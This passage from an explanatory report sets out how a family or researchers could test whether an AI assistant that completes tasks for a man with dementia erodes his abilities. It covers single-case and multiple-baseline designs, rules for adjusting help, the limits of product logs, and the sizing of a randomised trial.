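The most serious problem is how families choose which task to hand over. If Peter gave up the groceries because he was already finding them harder, his grocery score would have risen faster anyway. The family could prevent this bias by tossing a coin to decide which task the agent does, provided Peter doesn't mind which one he keeps.

One of the two tasks may also be harder to retain than the other. If the supermarket redesigned its website in May, some of the 8 points would be due to the redesign. Ideally, the tasks would be similar enough that Peter would lose both skills at the same rate, but different enough that practising one doesn't help with the other. Two bills on the same banking website would be too similar, because paying one would keep him in practice for both and hide any effect of disuse.

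The probes can also hide erosion, because each one gives a little practice. If Peter orders groceries every day during the fortnight but books the minibus only once a week, some of his improvement at ordering groceries may come from the extra practice rather than from recovering lost ability. Giving both tasks the same number of sessions would make the comparison fairer.

Helen's expectations can also bias the scores. If she believes the agent is harming her father, she may step in sooner when he hesitates over the groceries. Someone who doesn't know which task the agent does could score videos instead. Families also tend to act after an unusually bad week, and the next week is usually better whatever they do, which is another reason to use the middle of several scores.

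### Single-case designs

Helen's check is a simple version of a single-case experiment, in which researchers measure a person repeatedly while introducing or removing something. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016) explains that the most basic form, a period without the treatment followed by a period with it, is weak because anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause. In dementia, something else is always changing. Guidelines therefore call for the effect to appear at least three times.

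One way to check whether help is eroding ability is a withdrawal design, in which researchers introduce the treatment, take it away and often bring it back. Dallery and Raiff paid four teenagers with diabetes to test their blood sugar. The teenagers averaged 1.7 tests a day before the payments, 5.7 during them and 3.1 afterwards. The trial of COACH, the handwashing prompter, also used a withdrawal design.

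Withdrawal works for reversible effects. *Chapter 18 Single case designs* points out that it doesn't suit treatments with lasting effects, because a learned skill won't vanish when the lessons stop. Likewise, if full completion had permanently destroyed Peter's skill at ordering groceries, taking the agent away wouldn't bring it back, and Helen could wrongly conclude that the agent had done no harm. Only the comparison with the minibus would reveal such a loss.

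In a multiple-baseline design, researchers introduce the treatment at different times for different people or tasks. If the agent does three of Peter's tasks, Peter could start practising one in the first week, another in the third and the last in the fifth, with probes of all three throughout. If each score improves only when he starts practising that task, a good week or a new pair of glasses is unlikely to explain the gains.

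*Cognitive rehabilitation for early stage Alzheimer's disease* (Kelly, Lawlor and colleagues, 2017) used this design to test an eight-week programme. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* (Hanniffy and Kelly) also used the design and shows some of its difficulties. The researchers fixed the starting times in advance and randomly assigned staff to them, so they couldn't choose a convenient moment to begin. But some staff were already improving when their training began, some phases had fewer than five measurements, and one care assistant may have applied what they learned on the first task to the others, as Peter could.

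#### Limits in a progressive illness

Experiments on one person are easiest to interpret when the condition is stable, and *N of 1 trials and the optimal individualisation of drug treatments* advises against them in rapidly progressing diseases. Alzheimer's disease usually progresses slowly enough for experiments with phases of a week or two, but when phases last months, the person may decline during them. Boyd and colleagues reassessed seven people with dementia between two and a half and eight months after their study began, and three had possibly got worse.

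A disuse effect probably takes months to build up, so a family can't test for it by starting and stopping the help several times, as a doctor might with a painkiller. But they can restore practice quickly, and an improvement then is more convincing evidence than a decline while the agent was helping. Peter's illness could explain why he gets worse while the agent does the groceries, but it wouldn't usually explain why he improves when he starts practising again.

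A standard t-test on one person's repeated scores can find an effect that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but each score tends to resemble the ones just before it, as De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues (2025) explain in *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*.

A family can use a simpler check that Dallery and colleagues describe. Suppose Peter's five groceries scores were 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24 in July, and 14, 15, 15, 17 and 20 after practice. Four of the five later scores, or 80%, are below the lowest earlier one. By a common rule of thumb, 70–90% counts as effective and 50–70% as questionable. This is only a rough guide, but it keeps Helen from making too much of one good day.

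### When to raise or lower the help

Peter will eventually need more help, whatever the probes show. No study described here has tested rules for when to increase it, so the numbers below are judgements that a family or designer could adjust.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| He is in danger, even once | Take over or remove the dangerous step immediately |
| The strongest prompt fails at the same step on three days out of five | Do that step for him and leave him the rest |
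| He becomes distressed | Stop for the day and look for a cause; if it happens again, share the task or take it over |
| He wants to stop | Stop now, and ask at a calmer time whether he wants to give the task up |

Noticing when the agent is helping too much is just as important, and people rarely complain about it. Peter may start a step before the prompt comes, or manage it easily when the agent is offline. He may wait for the agent at a step he did alone last month, or do much better in a probe than his usual level of help would suggest. In any of these cases, the agent can reduce its help at that step by one level for a few days and see what happens.

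Help that starts during an illness easily becomes permanent. If the agent takes over booking the minibus while Peter has a chest infection, it should set a date to offer the job back to him. Otherwise, he could recover and still lose the task.

The agent should also stop running probes once Peter needs someone to do every step and no result would change what the agent does, because another probe would only make him fail again.

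### What product logs can and cannot show

An assistant's records look like an easy substitute for all this because they can show how often it prompted Peter, which prompt worked, how long he paused and how often he said "Just do it." They could also reveal a change too gradual for Helen to notice, such as a pause at the payment page that grows from five seconds to thirty over a year.

But logs record Peter's performance with help available, not his ability. Fewer prompts could mean that he is improving, that he has stopped using the assistant or that Helen is now doing the task. More prompts could mean that he is declining or that a software update made the assistant prompt sooner. Just over half of COACH's prompts were unnecessary, so counting them all as needed would have roughly doubled the true figure.

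If Helen places an order from Peter's account, the log will show it as his. Dallery and colleagues recommend that researchers who collect data remotely confirm, for example by video, who produced it. A family could do this less intrusively by giving Helen her own login.

Companies also tend to count finished tasks and frequent use as success. Both figures would rise if Peter stopped doing anything for himself.

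Logs would be much more useful if the assistant, with Peter's agreement, picked one in five harmless prompts at random and delayed it by ten seconds. If he often carries on by himself during those delays, the assistant has been prompting him too early. Because the delays are random, good and bad days should balance out over time. This would measure whether he needs a prompt at that moment, but not what he could do without the assistant.

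### A trial that would answer the question

Checks on Peter alone can help him, but they can't show how often AI assistants erode ability. That would take a randomised trial comparing an agent that pays people's bills, an assistant that prompts them as they pay, and no AI assistant. The trial could enrol people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia who still pay at least some of their own bills and would be content with any of the three arrangements. The group without an assistant would keep their usual help.

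Cash and colleagues describe a school experiment with a similar structure. They also ask whether occasional refresher training could preserve skills that people hand over to AI. A larger trial could test this by adding a fourth group, whose agent hands one bill back to them to pay every three months.

The trial should last at least a year, because a shorter one could miss a slow disuse effect. The main outcome would be the assistance score on a practice bill, with the person's usual assistant switched off. Everyone would be tested at the start, at six months and at twelve months. Each test would be done twice, at least a week apart, in case switching off the assistant flusters them. Raters would score the videos without knowing which group each person was in. People whose agent had been paying their bills would then have four weeks of prompted practice and a final test, to separate recoverable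 loss from loss that may be permanent.

#### How many people

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

15.7 ÷ d²

people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Nobody has published the spread of assistance scores for bill-paying, so a pilot study would have to measure it. Reed and colleagues offer a rough stand-in. The people in their study lost about 4.9 points a year in instrumental activities, and the standard deviation was 11.8. If full completion made people decline half as fast again, they would lose an extra 2.4 points in a year, or about 0.2 of a standard deviation.

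That requires about 390 people per group. Adjusting for starting scores would cut this to about 200, if scores a year apart correlate at 0.7. If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial would need to enrol about 270 per group, or 800 in all. With 40% dropout, as in Ghani and colleagues' app trial, it would need about 1,000, which is close to the number they enrolled.

The effect on bill-paying could well be larger than the effect on everyday activities in general. If it were 0.4 of a standard deviation, 200 people would be enough even if a quarter dropped out. The researchers would also have to decide how small a loss is worth detecting. *Deriving meaningful within‐patient change thresholds for the ADCS‐ADL* (Ritchie, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear consensus on this for the scale that Reed and colleagues used.

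#### When to stop

The researchers should set the stopping rules before anyone joins. A participant would leave their assigned arrangement if they asked to, if it repeatedly distressed them, or if they missed an essential payment or lost more than a fixed sum. Those who left could still take the final tests if willing, because excluding everyone who struggled would make the arrangement look better than it was.

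An independent committee should also review the results halfway through. It could stop the trial if the group whose agent pays the bills had lost much more unaided ability than the others, using a strict threshold such as p < 0.001 to reduce the risk of stopping because of a chance difference. It should also be able to stop the trial and offer the agent to the other two groups if people in them were losing far more money to missed bills and fraud, or becoming depressed, as some residents did in the New Zealand activity programme.
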